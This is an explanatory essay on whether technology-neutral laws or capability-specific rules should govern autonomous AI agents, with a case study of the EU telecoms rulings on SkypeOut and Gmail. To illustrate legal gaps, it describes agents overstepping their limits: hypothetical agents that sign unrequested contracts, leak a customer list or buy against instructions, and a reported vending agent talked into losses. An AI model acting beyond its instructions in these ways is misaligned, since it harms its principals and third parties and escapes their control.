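# Can technology-neutral laws govern autonomous AI agents, or are capability-specific rules needed?

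## What technology-neutral law, capability-specific rules and AI agents are

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions, with little human approval of each step. Most laws that apply to agents do not mention AI. Contract law, data protection law, negligence and the criminal law on hacking regulate what people do, or the harm they cause, whatever software they use. Legislators are now deciding whether such technology-neutral laws are enough, or whether agents need capability-specific rules, which apply because of what a system can do.

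In November 2026, Amazon began letting business customers of AWS Marketplace, its online software store, give an agent a budget and let it buy some products without waiting for a person (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). An agent building a company website, for example, might choose an outside vendor to run the login page and perhaps pay for a month's use to test it. Suppose the agent instead signs the firm up for a year and copies its customer list to the vendor to see whether the login page works. Nobody ordered either step. Does the firm owe the vendor for the year? Has it broken data protection law? If the disclosure harms a customer, can she sue the firm, the company that built the agent, or the company that trained the model inside it? A court would have to apply words such as "accept", "disclose" and "reasonable care" to a chain of actions that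 no person chose.

### Three kinds of rule

A technology-neutral law regulates conduct or effects without naming or favouring a technology, though legal scholars attach further meanings to "neutral" beyond this core one. For example, a limit on the sulphur dioxide that a power station may emit is neutral because the owner can meet it by burning cleaner coal, treating the smoke or switching to gas.

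A technology-specific rule has a scope or duties that depend on a named technology or technique. For example, a law could require every power station to fit one named type of filter, even if its owner had found a better method.

A capability-specific rule applies to a system because of what it can do. One example is a licence requirement for self-driving vehicles. The maker needs a licence whether the car navigates by laser or by camera, but does not need one for a car that has the same sensors and cannot drive itself. When a capability is hard to measure, legislators sometimes use a proxy. Some AI laws, for instance, apply to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is above a threshold.

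Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, similarly sorted the possible triggers for AI rules by how developers make a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. He illustrated the last with two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy products. Both might run on the same model, in which case a rule about technique would treat them alike even though only the second can spend its owner's money.

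The boundaries between these kinds of rule are not sharp. Schuett classes self-driving as a use, although the industry standard he cites grades cars by six levels of automation, which nearly describe what the car can do. A single statute can also combine different kinds of rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is mostly technology-neutral in its wording, but its protection for people subject to automated decisions depends partly on whether a system decides without human involvement, which Schuett counts as a capability.

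The distinction between technology-neutral and capability-specific law is separate from an older one between general standards and precise rules. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard and "drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a precise rule, but both apply to any kind of car. The sulphur limit is also neutral, and compliance with it can be measured on a meter. A capability-specific rule, by contrast, can be very vague. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing the most advanced models, would confine its rules to models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", a phrase that is difficult to define in law. One option in the paper is for an expert regulator to keep a list of such capabilities and revise it. The paper notes that the list might prove too rigid for the pace of AI progress, or that regulators might keep lengthening it until it overburdened developers.

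Schuett is more hopeful because he thinks many capabilities can be settled with a yes or no, such as whether a machine can move physical objects. The two positions are compatible, since it is easy to check whether an agent can make a purchase, but deciding whether it is dangerous takes judgment. Schuett himself doubted that lawyers could define a future system's general intelligence precisely enough for a statute.

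Both technology-neutral and capability-specific laws can impose duties before harm occurs or require compensation afterwards. Neutral law often works through lawsuits after an accident, and capability-specific law through licences beforehand. But a neutral law can also require a permit before a factory of any kind opens, and a capability-specific rule can make the insurer of a self-driving car pay whomever the car injures. Someone who argues for capability-specific law because agents need checks before release must therefore also show that a neutral duty, such as a risk assessment for any hazardous activity, would be inadequate.

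### What makes a system an agent

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven laws, guidance documents and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act, for one, defines only the wider class of "AI systems". A workable definition therefore has to start from what agents do, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five functions. The website example contains all of them:

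- The agent plans, which means that it breaks "build a website" into smaller tasks and puts them in order.
- It uses outside tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment service.
- It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one.
- It changes something in the outside world: it sends an email, alters a file, places an order.
- It adjusts to feedback. If the first vendor's login page fails the test, it tries another.

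Tool use is the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which only produces text. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) contrasts "copilots", which supply content on request, with "autopilots", which take actions to reach a goal. An agent combines a model with ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly, passes its output to the tools and controls what the model may access.

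Osmond and Jego conclude that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and has permission to write to a database has a good deal. If they are right, a rule based on training compute uses the wrong measure, or at least only one of the measures that matter. Their argument holds for what makes a system an agent, but it is less useful for judging how much harm the agent can do, because with the same tools and permissions a more capable model can find and carry out plans that a weaker one cannot.

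They also object to treating autonomy as a sliding scale, because a system either runs in such a loop or does not. Nannini and colleagues describe a range, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. The range seems more useful for legal purposes. On Amazon's marketplace, a firm can require a person to approve every purchase or let the agent buy certain categories of product on its own, and the software may be the same in both cases. If an employee clicked "approve", a court can examine that person's decision.

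Several parties are involved with any agent. The developer builds the AI model or the agent, and often different firms build the two. The deployer, which some statutes call the "operator", puts the agent into use. The user is the person whose instructions it carries out, and a third party is anyone else whom its actions affect. In the website case, the firm is the deployer, the product manager who asked for the site is the user, and the vendor and the customers on the copied list are third parties. One person can hold two roles, as when a consumer connects her accounts to a personal assistant and is both deployer and user. Osmond and Jego point out that a firm changes what a system can do when it takes a freely available model, builds its own loop around it and connects it to a live database. Under the definitions above, the firm then becomes a developer as well.

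By the end of 2026 such agents were ordinary consumer products. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's assistant, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its own assistants, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects. Some of these actions still need the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. An executive at the compliance company Vanta told Shao that he expects companies'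 agents to make small, frequent purchases alone, but people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

### Coverage, fit and enforcement

A law's ability to govern systems like these depends on the same three things whether the law is technology-neutral or capability-specific.

Whether a law covers AI agents depends on its wording. Schuett distinguishes two ways a legal definition can fail. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation. For example, a rule for every machine that can move physical objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. It is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do need regulation. A duty on firms whose software gives financial advice, for instance, might not cover an agent that buys shares without giving advice.

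Fit concerns what the law assumes. A rule can clearly cover an agent's act and still give an odd result because its drafters had a person in mind. Payment disputes are a likely example. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, said in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* in November 2026 that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised an AI to act. The article compares this to lending somebody a credit card. That comparison works well enough when the agent picks the wrong size, but badly when the customer told it not to buy anything.

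Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) starts from that last situation, which shows why enforcement needs a separate test of whether anyone can detect and prove a breach. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent places the order. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent standing permission to use the account weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid digital token and completes the sale, while the instruction not to buy never leaves the provider's system. A court that could order all three companies to hand over their logs might well work out what happened,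 but few people will go to court over such a small purchase.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues more broadly that no technical infrastructure yet attributes and enforces liability for agents' acts in real time and at the scale on which agents operate. Most existing law would fail that standard for human conduct too, since courts work from evidence that the parties gather afterwards. The shirt example is more worrying because the evidence is hard to gather even after the event.

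### Assumptions about people

Laws written for people rely on assumptions about people, and four of these matter most to whether the laws fit AI agents. Several can still hold for an agent, for example when its deployer requires human approval for each purchase. The laws fit less well as fewer actions require approval.

One assumption is that there is an identifiable decision. A human buyer at some point decides to buy, but the website agent reads vendors' pages, ranks them, opens a trial and chooses annual over monthly billing, and it is not obvious which step is the decision to spend a year's fees. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. According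 to the paper, no single faulty output explains the failure, which extended across the whole operation.

Many legal rules also depend on a human state of mind, such as intention, knowledge, consent or dishonesty. A court can look to the people behind the agent, but the product manager in the website case had only a website in mind. In a starker example from Kolt, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms and methods the user has authorised, or when the agent should check with the user. Courts already handle a similar problem with companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them the knowledge of their directors and staff. Usually someone in the company knew or intended the thing in question, but there may be no such person behind an agent's action. Kolt thinks the common law of agency, the body of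 rules on people who act for others, offers principles for such cases, but he is less sure that its usual tools, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

Negligence also depends heavily on the assumption that behaviour is foreseeable. Osmond and Jego hold that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable by the developer, because the agent generates its own path to the goal. There is evidence for a modest version of this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a later version of the vending agent, placed in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Hardly anyone would have predicted the order for fish, but an agent with a budget and customers trying to talk it into things will predictably waste some money. A claimant in negligence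 generally has to show only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact route to it. Some unwanted actions also result from foreseeable human mistakes. Osmond and Jego themselves say elsewhere in the paper that when an agent reaches personal data it does not need, the cause is a developer's failure to restrict its access.

Finally, much law is written on the assumption that one party is responsible, or at most a few with clear roles. The copied customer list involved the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the agent, the deployer who set the budget and permissions, and the user who typed the request. Each controlled part of what happened and may have known little about the rest. Agents can also hand tasks to other agents, which adds more firms. Writing a law specifically for AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues find the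 same assumption in the EU AI Act, which divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and they argue that agents widen the gaps in what each knows about the others.

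## The arguments for and against technology-neutral law

Legislators were arguing about technology-neutral law long before companies sold AI agents. The European Union made neutrality a guiding principle of its telecoms rules in 2002, and the US Congress has written both neutral and specific surveillance laws since the 1960s. Most of the scholarship therefore concerns telephones, satellites and copied music. It is still relevant to regulating agents, because it shows what legislators hoped to gain from neutral wording and how often they got it.

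### What "neutral" can mean

People who call for neutral law often want different things. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found them using the term in divergent senses, and Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, separate three:

- The law should set a result and let firms choose the means, as the sulphur limit does. Such a rule is a performance standard, whereas a design standard dictates the equipment.
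- The same principles should apply to every technology. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in general terms, so the regulator can act against a new kind of business without fear of exceeding its powers.
- Regulators should not steer a market towards the technology or structure they prefer. European authorities did the opposite in the 1990s, when they imposed the GSM standard on mobile networks to create a European market for handsets.

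A law can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. The EU's 2002 telecoms framework applied the same competition test to all networks, but the remedies differed by technology. Regulators could make the owner of a copper network open it to rivals, but not the owners of other kinds of network. Since 2009 the EU has also required most radio licences to let the operator choose the technology. But Maxwell and Bourreau point out that engineers divide up the frequencies with particular technologies in mind, and that this division largely determines which technologies an operator can use.

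The same can happen with agents. A law requiring the account holder to click "confirm" before every online purchase would apply one principle to every shopper and program. But it would also prescribe how to prevent unwanted purchases and outlaw the autonomous buying that Amazon now allows on its marketplace.

According to Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Reed also distinguished three aims behind neutral drafting. Legislators may want a law that lasts, treats online and offline conduct alike, or encourages people to develop and adopt a technology. The third aim is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments should not steer markets.

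### The case for neutral law

The most familiar argument for technology-neutral law is that statutes outlast the technologies they name. Ohm's main example is the US law on foreign intelligence surveillance. As passed in 1978, it let agencies listen to a foreigner abroad almost freely if the call travelled by satellite, but set significant obstacles if it travelled by cable. By 2006, fibre-optic cables carried about 99 per cent of the world's long-distance communications. Officials complained that the statute now protected foreign suspects whom Congress had never meant to protect, and Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets in 2007 and 2008.

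Ohm accepts that neutral laws last longer, but he thinks this example is weaker than it looks. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, said the officials had exaggerated the history, because in 1978 cables and satellites both carried many transoceanic calls. Congress may therefore have had a good reason to treat them differently. Ohm had not established which history was right, but he suspects Congress failed to find out because it put too much faith in neutrality.

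Neutral law also means regulators don't have to predict which technology will win. Maxwell and Bourreau argue that a rule that specifies a technology goes out of date, shuts out rival products and gives powerful firms something to lobby for. Regulators are more likely to guess wrong when a market changes quickly. The GSM mobile standard is a difficult case for their argument, since policymakers considered mandating it critical to a European handset market. Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have worked better.

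A rule that sets only a result can cost more to enforce, and small firms may have to guess which equipment will satisfy it. Maxwell and Bourreau also think such rules may be inappropriate where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be very dangerous, as at a nuclear power station. This exception matters for AI agents because an inspector can measure sulphur at a chimney but has no comparable way to check that an agent with access to a bank's payment system will keep to its instructions.

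Another argument for technology-neutral law is that the law should treat like conduct alike, whatever tool a person uses. Ohm agrees but denies that a principle of neutrality adds anything. He describes a dispute over whether US border officers may search a laptop as freely as a pad of paper. The law professor Nathan Sales invoked technological neutrality to argue for one rule for both. Civil liberties groups answered that a laptop holds so much personal information that it is more like a home. Ohm thinks the comparison of privacy risks should settle the question, and that anyone who also appeals to neutrality is counting the similarity twice.

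Ohm seems logically right, but a presumption in favour of neutrality could still be useful if legislators tend to make the comparison badly. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that they do. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He thinks people usually exaggerate how much of the problem is new.

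### Durability and legal certainty

Wording broad enough to cover any future invention tends to give little guidance about a particular one. The US Copyright Act, for example, defines copies to include objects that hold a work by any method "now known or later developed". That phrase will never be obsolete, but the maker of a new device can't tell from it which uses a court will allow. By contrast, a 1986 US law on telephone surveillance covered devices that record the numbers a person dials. Its wording was clear to any police officer but did not fit email.

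Koops (2006) argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that legislation should avoid referring to specific technologies only to the extent that it can both last and provide enough legal certainty. That extent depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. These factors conflict for AI agents. The technology changes month by month, which favours abstract wording, but firms already let agents buy software and need to know now whether the contracts bind them.

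Koops suggests several ways to ease the conflict. Parliament can legislate at more than one level, with a broad duty in the statute and the details in rules that are easier to amend. It can also use open-ended wording, or mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate them periodically. A law on AI purchasing agents might require deployers to keep effective control of software that spends their money. A regulator could then set the amount above which a person must approve a purchase, and review that limit every two years.

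Arrangements like this need a regulator that keeps its rules up to date. Dickinson warns of "ossification", in which an agency faces so much procedure that it stops revising its rules. Uncertainty about the broad duty can also discourage investment in the meantime. Maxwell and Bourreau report that established European telephone companies complained of not knowing whether they would have to share new fibre networks with rivals, and said this held back investment. The companies had an interest in an exemption, so their complaint is weak evidence of how much investment was lost.

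### Laws that expire with their technology

Ohm sees the short life of technology-specific laws as an advantage. The Pen Register Act, a 1986 telephone law, expanded from landlines to cordless phones and then mobiles without Congress acting, because people dialled numbers on all of them. The Act did not extend to the internet, so when the Justice Department wanted to use it to collect the addressing information on internet messages, the department had to ask Congress, which refused the first few times and agreed in 2001.

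Ohm calls this a "technology sunset". An ordinary sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date, which is hard to choose. With a four-year term, Congress would have had to renew the Act in 1990, when little had changed. With a ten-year term, it would have reviewed the Act in 1996, when the internet was still young, and not again until 2006. Because the law depended on dialled numbers, the question arose just as the internet spread. The share of American households using the internet at home rose from 18 per cent in 1997 to 41.5 per cent in 2000.

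Ohm's contrasting example is a technology-neutral 1994 statute that requires telecommunications carriers to build systems the police can wiretap. Before passing it, Congress heard evidence mainly about digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet telephony, despite objections from universities and libraries, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Ohm objects that the law came to cover more than the evidence on which Congress had based it. He also distrusts the executive branch to make such decisions, because it tends to see only the security side of debates over security and privacy.

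This argument for democratic reconsideration has force wherever a neutral law lets officials decide a question that no legislature has debated. But the history of the Pen Register Act also counts against it. The gap in the old law brought the question to Congress but did not ensure a calm debate. Congress amended the law in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, accepting changes similar to those the Justice Department had proposed for several years.

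The argument also depends on who needs the new law. In surveillance, a government agency that wants more power has good reason to ask for it. But if a law protects consumers from AI agents that make purchases, and a new kind of agent falls outside its wording, the firms that sell it gain from the gap and have little reason to mention it. Consumers may not notice until many of them have lost money.

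Ohm limits his argument to surveillance and concedes that specific statutes need technology-neutral law to fall back on. When a surveillance statute no longer applies, the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches still does, and telephone companies are reluctant to help the government without clear legal authority. For AI agents, the fallback would be contract, negligence and criminal law. If those work badly for agents, letting a specific law lapse is much riskier than it was for the Pen Register Act.

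Ohm's advice on drafting is close to capability-specific law. Congress once required reports on an FBI interception tool by its model name, DCS-1000. Ohm considers that far too narrow, while a law on "surveillance software" would be too broad. He would use terms one or two levels more general than the product name, such as "keystroke logging software" or "heat sensing cameras", which describe what a device does. The equivalent for agents might be "software that can make purchases without approval", which would cover the agents on Amazon's marketplace whichever model they ran on.

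### When the same words have unequal effects

Copyright scholars object instead that identical wording can produce unequal results. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, contrasts neutrality with "technology blindness", in which a court applies the same words to old and new technologies and ignores the differences between them. Two decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada illustrate the contrast. In one, broadcasters licensed to broadcast certain works had also made digital copies of them in the process. The court held that these copies triggered the owner's rights like any others, even though analogue and digital broadcasters copy in different ways.

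In the other case, the court had to judge how much a service used copyright music when it streamed samples to consumers. It declined to count the total number of samples, because that would have put digital services at a disadvantage. Craig wants judges to go further by asking what copyright is for and adjusting the rights to keep serving that purpose as technology changes. She therefore defends neutrality in one sense, although she doubts that any law can be fully neutral.

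Judges have good reason to hesitate before following her. In the broadcasting case, the majority said that technological neutrality could not change the express terms of the statute. A court that interprets a statute by its purpose may reach a fairer result, but it makes the law harder to predict, which is the drawback Koops identified.

Craig's point applies readily to AI agents. A law might punish firms for *knowingly* making false statements to customers. If a salesman lies about a product, he knows it, and a court may attribute his knowledge to the firm. If an AI agent makes the same false statement, perhaps nobody knew it was false. The same wording covers both cases, but a firm that replaced its sales staff with software would then have a defence that a competitor with human staff lacks. A purposive court might close this gap by asking whether the firm took steps to prevent false statements,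 but it would then be applying a standard closer to negligence than to knowledge.

In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg (2016) argues that copyright law should abandon technology-neutral drafting. According to Linford (2016), one of his objections is that supposedly neutral law favours established firms over innovators. Greenberg proposes a broad right to exploit a work commercially within listed categories of technology. An agency would decide whether a new technology was similar enough to fit a category. In most cases the innovator would pay a compulsory licence fee, instead of paying nothing or facing an injunction that closes the business.

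The case of Aereo, which sent local television broadcasts to individual subscribers over the internet, is poor evidence that either neutral or specific drafting is better, because the company lost under both. In 2014 the US Supreme Court applied a neutral definition and held that Aereo was performing the programmes publicly, because it resembled a cable company. Aereo then sought the compulsory licence available to cable companies, but failed because it did not meet the statute's more specific definition of a cable system. It soon went bankrupt.

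In *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, Linford replies to Greenberg, accepting much of his account of the problems but not his solution. Linford argues that some of the faults arise because courts fail to apply neutrality faithfully, and that others occur in any system where judges decide case by case. He also argues that an agency would struggle with the same comparisons between old and new technologies, and that courts could order a licence fee under the existing Act where an injunction would needlessly stifle innovation. This would help with AI agents too, since a judge can vary the remedy without a new definition of the technology.

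### General law and AI

Today's defenders of neutral law mostly want legislators to leave AI alone. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes the firmest position. It argues that there should be no AI regulation as such, because the law already forbids killing people, whether with a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI. It also ridicules the definition of AI in Colorado's statute as so broad that it is hard to exclude a light switch.

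The light switch joke makes a fair point about how broad the definition is, although the definition requires a system to "infer" how to produce its outputs, which a switch arguably does not do. The objection does not apply to a law on software that can make purchases without approval, because that law would not need to define AI. The hammer comparison helps AEI's case less than it seems to, because a person swings the hammer, and much of the law on killing depends on what that person intended. With an agent, a court may find that no one intended the harmful step.

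The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, makes a more detailed case for waiting in its comments to the White House on AI regulation. It would apply existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety while the government gathers evidence. ICLE argues that this would let a legislature write a better rule later, whereas acting early may ban useful products and miss the real harms, a mistake that is hard to reverse.

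ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial space flight. For years the law barred the aviation regulator from writing detailed safety rules for passenger spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks and get their consent. ICLE credits this restraint with helping an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations to grow. But the regulator could still license launches and protect the general public. Congress had therefore written a special law with checks before each flight, which is more than AEI would allow for AI. The passengers had also agreed to the risk, unlike the customers whose details the website agent copied. A firm cannot reliably take back a list of customers once it has disclosed it.

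ICLE also lists existing rules that don't fit machines. US aviation law requires pilots to hold a medical certificate, and the vehicle safety standards require a foot-operated brake. Exemptions are possible but slow. General Motors applied for one for a self-driving car in January 2018, waited 15 months for the regulator to invite public comments, and withdrew the application in 2020 without a decision. ICLE concludes that agencies should rewrite such rules as performance standards. The remedy is sensible, but in proposing it ICLE concedes that existing law will not always adapt without help. These rules also fail by blocking machines that might be safe, whereas most critics of neutral law worry that it won't stop harmful agents.

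Dickinson argues generally for relying on the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. The laws on contracts, compensation for injury and property all predate the technologies they now govern. He argues that legislatures lack the scattered and changing information needed to write good detailed rules for AI, and that large technology companies are well placed to shape those rules. Ohm criticizes technology-neutral statutes but gives some support to Dickinson's view. A judge who misunderstands a technology directly affects only the parties to one case, and later litigants can expose the error, while a legislature's mistake applies to everyone and is hard to repeal.

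That process depends on people bringing lawsuits. The buyer of an unwanted $30 shirt will not sue, so courts may hear very few of the disputes that agents most often cause. The cases they do hear will come years after the event, when developers may have replaced the agent several times. Kolt and *Law at the Speed of AI* doubt more generally that ordinary legal methods can keep up with systems that act so fast. But these are doubts about enforcement, and they apply equally to a capability-specific law that relies on the same courts and evidence. They support such a law only if it adds a way to improve enforcement, such as a duty to keep linked records of what an agent was told and what it did.

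### What each side would expect

If Dickinson, ICLE and AEI are right, courts and regulators should be able to apply contract law, data protection, negligence and the hacking statutes to agents with little new legislation, and laws tied to a particular technique will probably become outdated. Early electronic-signature laws and the computing threshold in the EU AI Act would be good places to check the second prediction.

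If Ohm is right, neutral laws will have little trouble covering agents and may reach too far, as officials extend old definitions to services that legislators never discussed. He would not consider it a failure if a specific statute did not cover an agent, provided the legislature then took up the question and the background law was adequate in the meantime. Craig's work suggests checking how well a rule fits agents, especially where it refers to knowledge, consent or a decision that only people used to make.

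Those who doubt ordinary legal methods would expect enforcement to break down even where a law covers AI agents and fits them well. They would also expect better results from laws that impose duties before a system is released, as the UK's self-driving law does, and might expect the EU AI Act to have benefited from its departures from neutrality. Koops's approach implies that the longest-lasting arrangement will combine a broad duty in the statute with detailed rules under it that someone has the power to revise and regularly does.

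## Telecoms: how a neutral definition covered SkypeOut and missed Gmail

Before 2002, European law had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks. That division made less sense once digital technology let companies deliver the same service over any of them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002), known as the Framework Directive, therefore put all transmission networks and services under one set of rules. Kamecke and Körber (2008), in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*, explain that the old differences between networks had kept firms on different networks from competing. If regulators kept separate rules as the networks converged, they risked rebuilding the barriers they were meant to remove.

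The directive required member states and their regulators to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of neutral rules. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, defined a neutral rule as one that neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in favour of one. It also allowed proportionate steps to promote a particular service, such as digital television, which uses the airwaves more efficiently. Regulators could therefore depart from neutrality for a good reason.

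Kamecke and Körber read the first condition as leaving the market to decide which technologies succeed. They read the second as allowing regulators to treat technologies differently only with justification. Both conditions concern a rule's effects, so nobody can tell whether a rule is neutral just by reading it. They give the example of the European Commission's list of markets that might need regulation, which used to refer to the "metallic" lines running to customers' homes. The Commission deleted "metallic" to make the list neutral. Kamecke and Körber object that the word identified a bottleneck, the copper network that former state monopolies had inherited, and had never expressed a preference for copper. Without it, the rules could extend to new fibre lines that nobody had inherited. They warn that neutrality can become a "Trojan Horse" for applying old rules to new services.

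They had in mind an ongoing dispute over VDSL, a faster kind of broadband line that Deutsche Telekom began installing in 2005. The Commission insisted that the German regulator include VDSL in the market it already regulated, because it carried much the same services as the older ADSL lines. Kamecke and Körber reply that if the services are the same, the regulated price of ADSL already limits what Deutsche Telekom can charge for VDSL. If they are different, VDSL is an innovation, and under the directive, regulators should be cautious with new markets. The Commission feared that rivals confined to ADSL might be unable to compete. Kamecke and Körber's argument holds only as long as customers see ADSL as a good substitute, which becomes less likely as they get used to faster connections.

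### The SkypeOut and Gmail rulings

Much of the framework applied to a company only if it provided an "electronic communications service". Such a service normally had to be paid for and had to consist "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic networks. The definition did not mention telephones, copper or radio. Recital 10 listed "electronic mail conveyance services" alongside voice telephony, so the legislators evidently thought the definition covered email.

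SkypeOut was a paid feature of Skype that let people call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer or smartphone. The caller's internet provider carried the voice signal to a gateway, and Skype paid telephone companies to carry it on to the landline or mobile. In May 2011 the Belgian telecoms regulator asked Skype to register as a provider. Skype replied that it did not transmit any signals itself. After five years of letters and hearings, the regulator fined the company €223,454, and Skype went to court.

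On 5 June 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU sided with the regulator in *Skype v IBPT*. Under a 2014 precedent, the test was who was responsible to the customer for the transmission, regardless of who owned the network. Skype's customers paid Skype and had no contract with the telephone companies, and Skype had made the agreements that allowed calls to reach telephones. Skype's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for transmission, but the court gave this no weight, since any provider could otherwise escape the law by adding such a clause. According to Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019), the ruling meant that Skype had to register and meet duties on data protection, security and access to emergency services.

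Eight days later the same five judges reached the opposite result on Gmail. In July 2012 the German regulator had ordered Google to register the service. When someone sends a message from Gmail, Google's servers find the recipient's mail server, split the message into packets and send them over the internet. The packets then cross other firms' networks, by routes that can change at any moment. Google argued that it had no control over this part of the journey.

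In *Google LLC v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019), the court accepted that Gmail conveyed signals, as Google had confirmed at the hearing, but held that the service did not consist wholly or mainly in conveying them. The sender's and recipient's internet providers, and the operators of the networks in between, did most of the conveying and were responsible for it. Google also ran some of its own networks in Germany. The court said Google might have to register those, but that running them did not make all its online services telecoms services. The German courts closed the case in February 2020, according to Clifford Chance (2020).

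The two rulings are consistent because Skype bought transmission and resold it to its customers, while Google relied on internet connections that its users had bought from someone else.

### The assumption behind "conveyance of signals"

The distinction is harder to defend from the user's side. A woman who called her mother's landline through SkypeOut was using a regulated service. If her mother installed Skype too, they could have the same conversation for free over the internet. The court left those free calls out of the case, but under the reasoning in Gmail, Skype would probably have had no telecoms duties for them.

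The definition worked as long as the company offering people a way to communicate also carried their messages or paid another company to carry them. That was a safe assumption for most of telecoms history. When the European Parliament and Council replaced the framework in *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), they acknowledged that the older rules reflected a time when firms were "vertically integrated", running both the network and the services on it.

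The internet separated carrying messages from providing the service people use to send them. Engineers describe it as a stack of layers. The lower layers move packets of data whatever they contain, and applications such as email run on top. A firm can therefore offer email to millions of people without owning or renting the lines that connect them. "Conveyance of signals" describes what happens in the lower layers. The phrase applied equally to copper, cable and radio, but not to firms that carried messages and firms that let people send them.

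In 2015 the administrative court in Cologne tried to close the gap by interpretation. It upheld the German regulator's order, refusing to treat the question as purely technical. It reasoned that people use Gmail to communicate at a distance, and that Google made the internet providers' transmission its own by using it for that purpose. This is close to the purpose-based reading that Craig recommends. Google answered that online banking also involves transmitting signals. The court could have replied that banks offer banking while email providers offer communication, but that distinction depends on the purpose of the service. The directive's wording was about signals, and the Court of Justice followed that wording.

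### Defining a service by its function

The European Electronic Communications Code, an EU directive from December 2018, had already replaced the definition by the time of the two rulings. Crowell & Moring's *The European Union Adopts a New Telecoms Code* gives two reasons for the change. National courts had disagreed about what the old definition covered, and consumers were replacing telephone calls with online services that were not subject to most telecoms duties, which arguably distorted competition.

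The Code keeps the conveyance of signals as one type of electronic communications service and adds two others, internet access and the "interpersonal communications service". The Parliament and Council defined the last by what it enables people to do, so it no longer matters whether the provider conveys any signals. The service must allow a direct, interactive exchange of information between a finite number of persons, and the people taking part must choose who receives it. Email, messaging apps and group chats qualify, but a blog does not, because its author cannot determine who reads it. A chat function inside an online game may also not qualify if it is only a minor feature that cannot work without the game.

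The Code also settles whether a free service like Gmail can be "normally provided for remuneration", which the court had not needed to decide. It can, because users' personal data or their viewing of advertisements may count as remuneration.

The new definition put email under only some of the rules for telephone companies. Services that connect people through public telephone numbers have more duties than services that do not, because they benefit from a system in which any number can reach any other. Legislators must show that the public interest requires any duty they place on the other services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) expected web-based email to face requirements on security and perhaps on access for law enforcement. In August 2025 an appeal court in Munich treated email hosting as an interpersonal service under German telecoms law. heise online's *Court rules email provider not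 required to disclose user inventory data* reports that, under the ruling, Google did not have to hand over personal data about its users, even if someone had used their addresses to publish illegal content on another platform.

The Code comes close to a capability-specific rule in one place. It defines a "very high capacity network" as one that performs as well as optical fibre would, measured by qualities such as bandwidth, delay and reliability. The Code does not require anyone to install fibre, and a wireless network can qualify if it matches that performance.

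### How long the correction took

The framework did achieve its first aim. Maxwell and Bourreau call its single competition test revolutionary for its time, and the EU has kept that approach through two major revisions.

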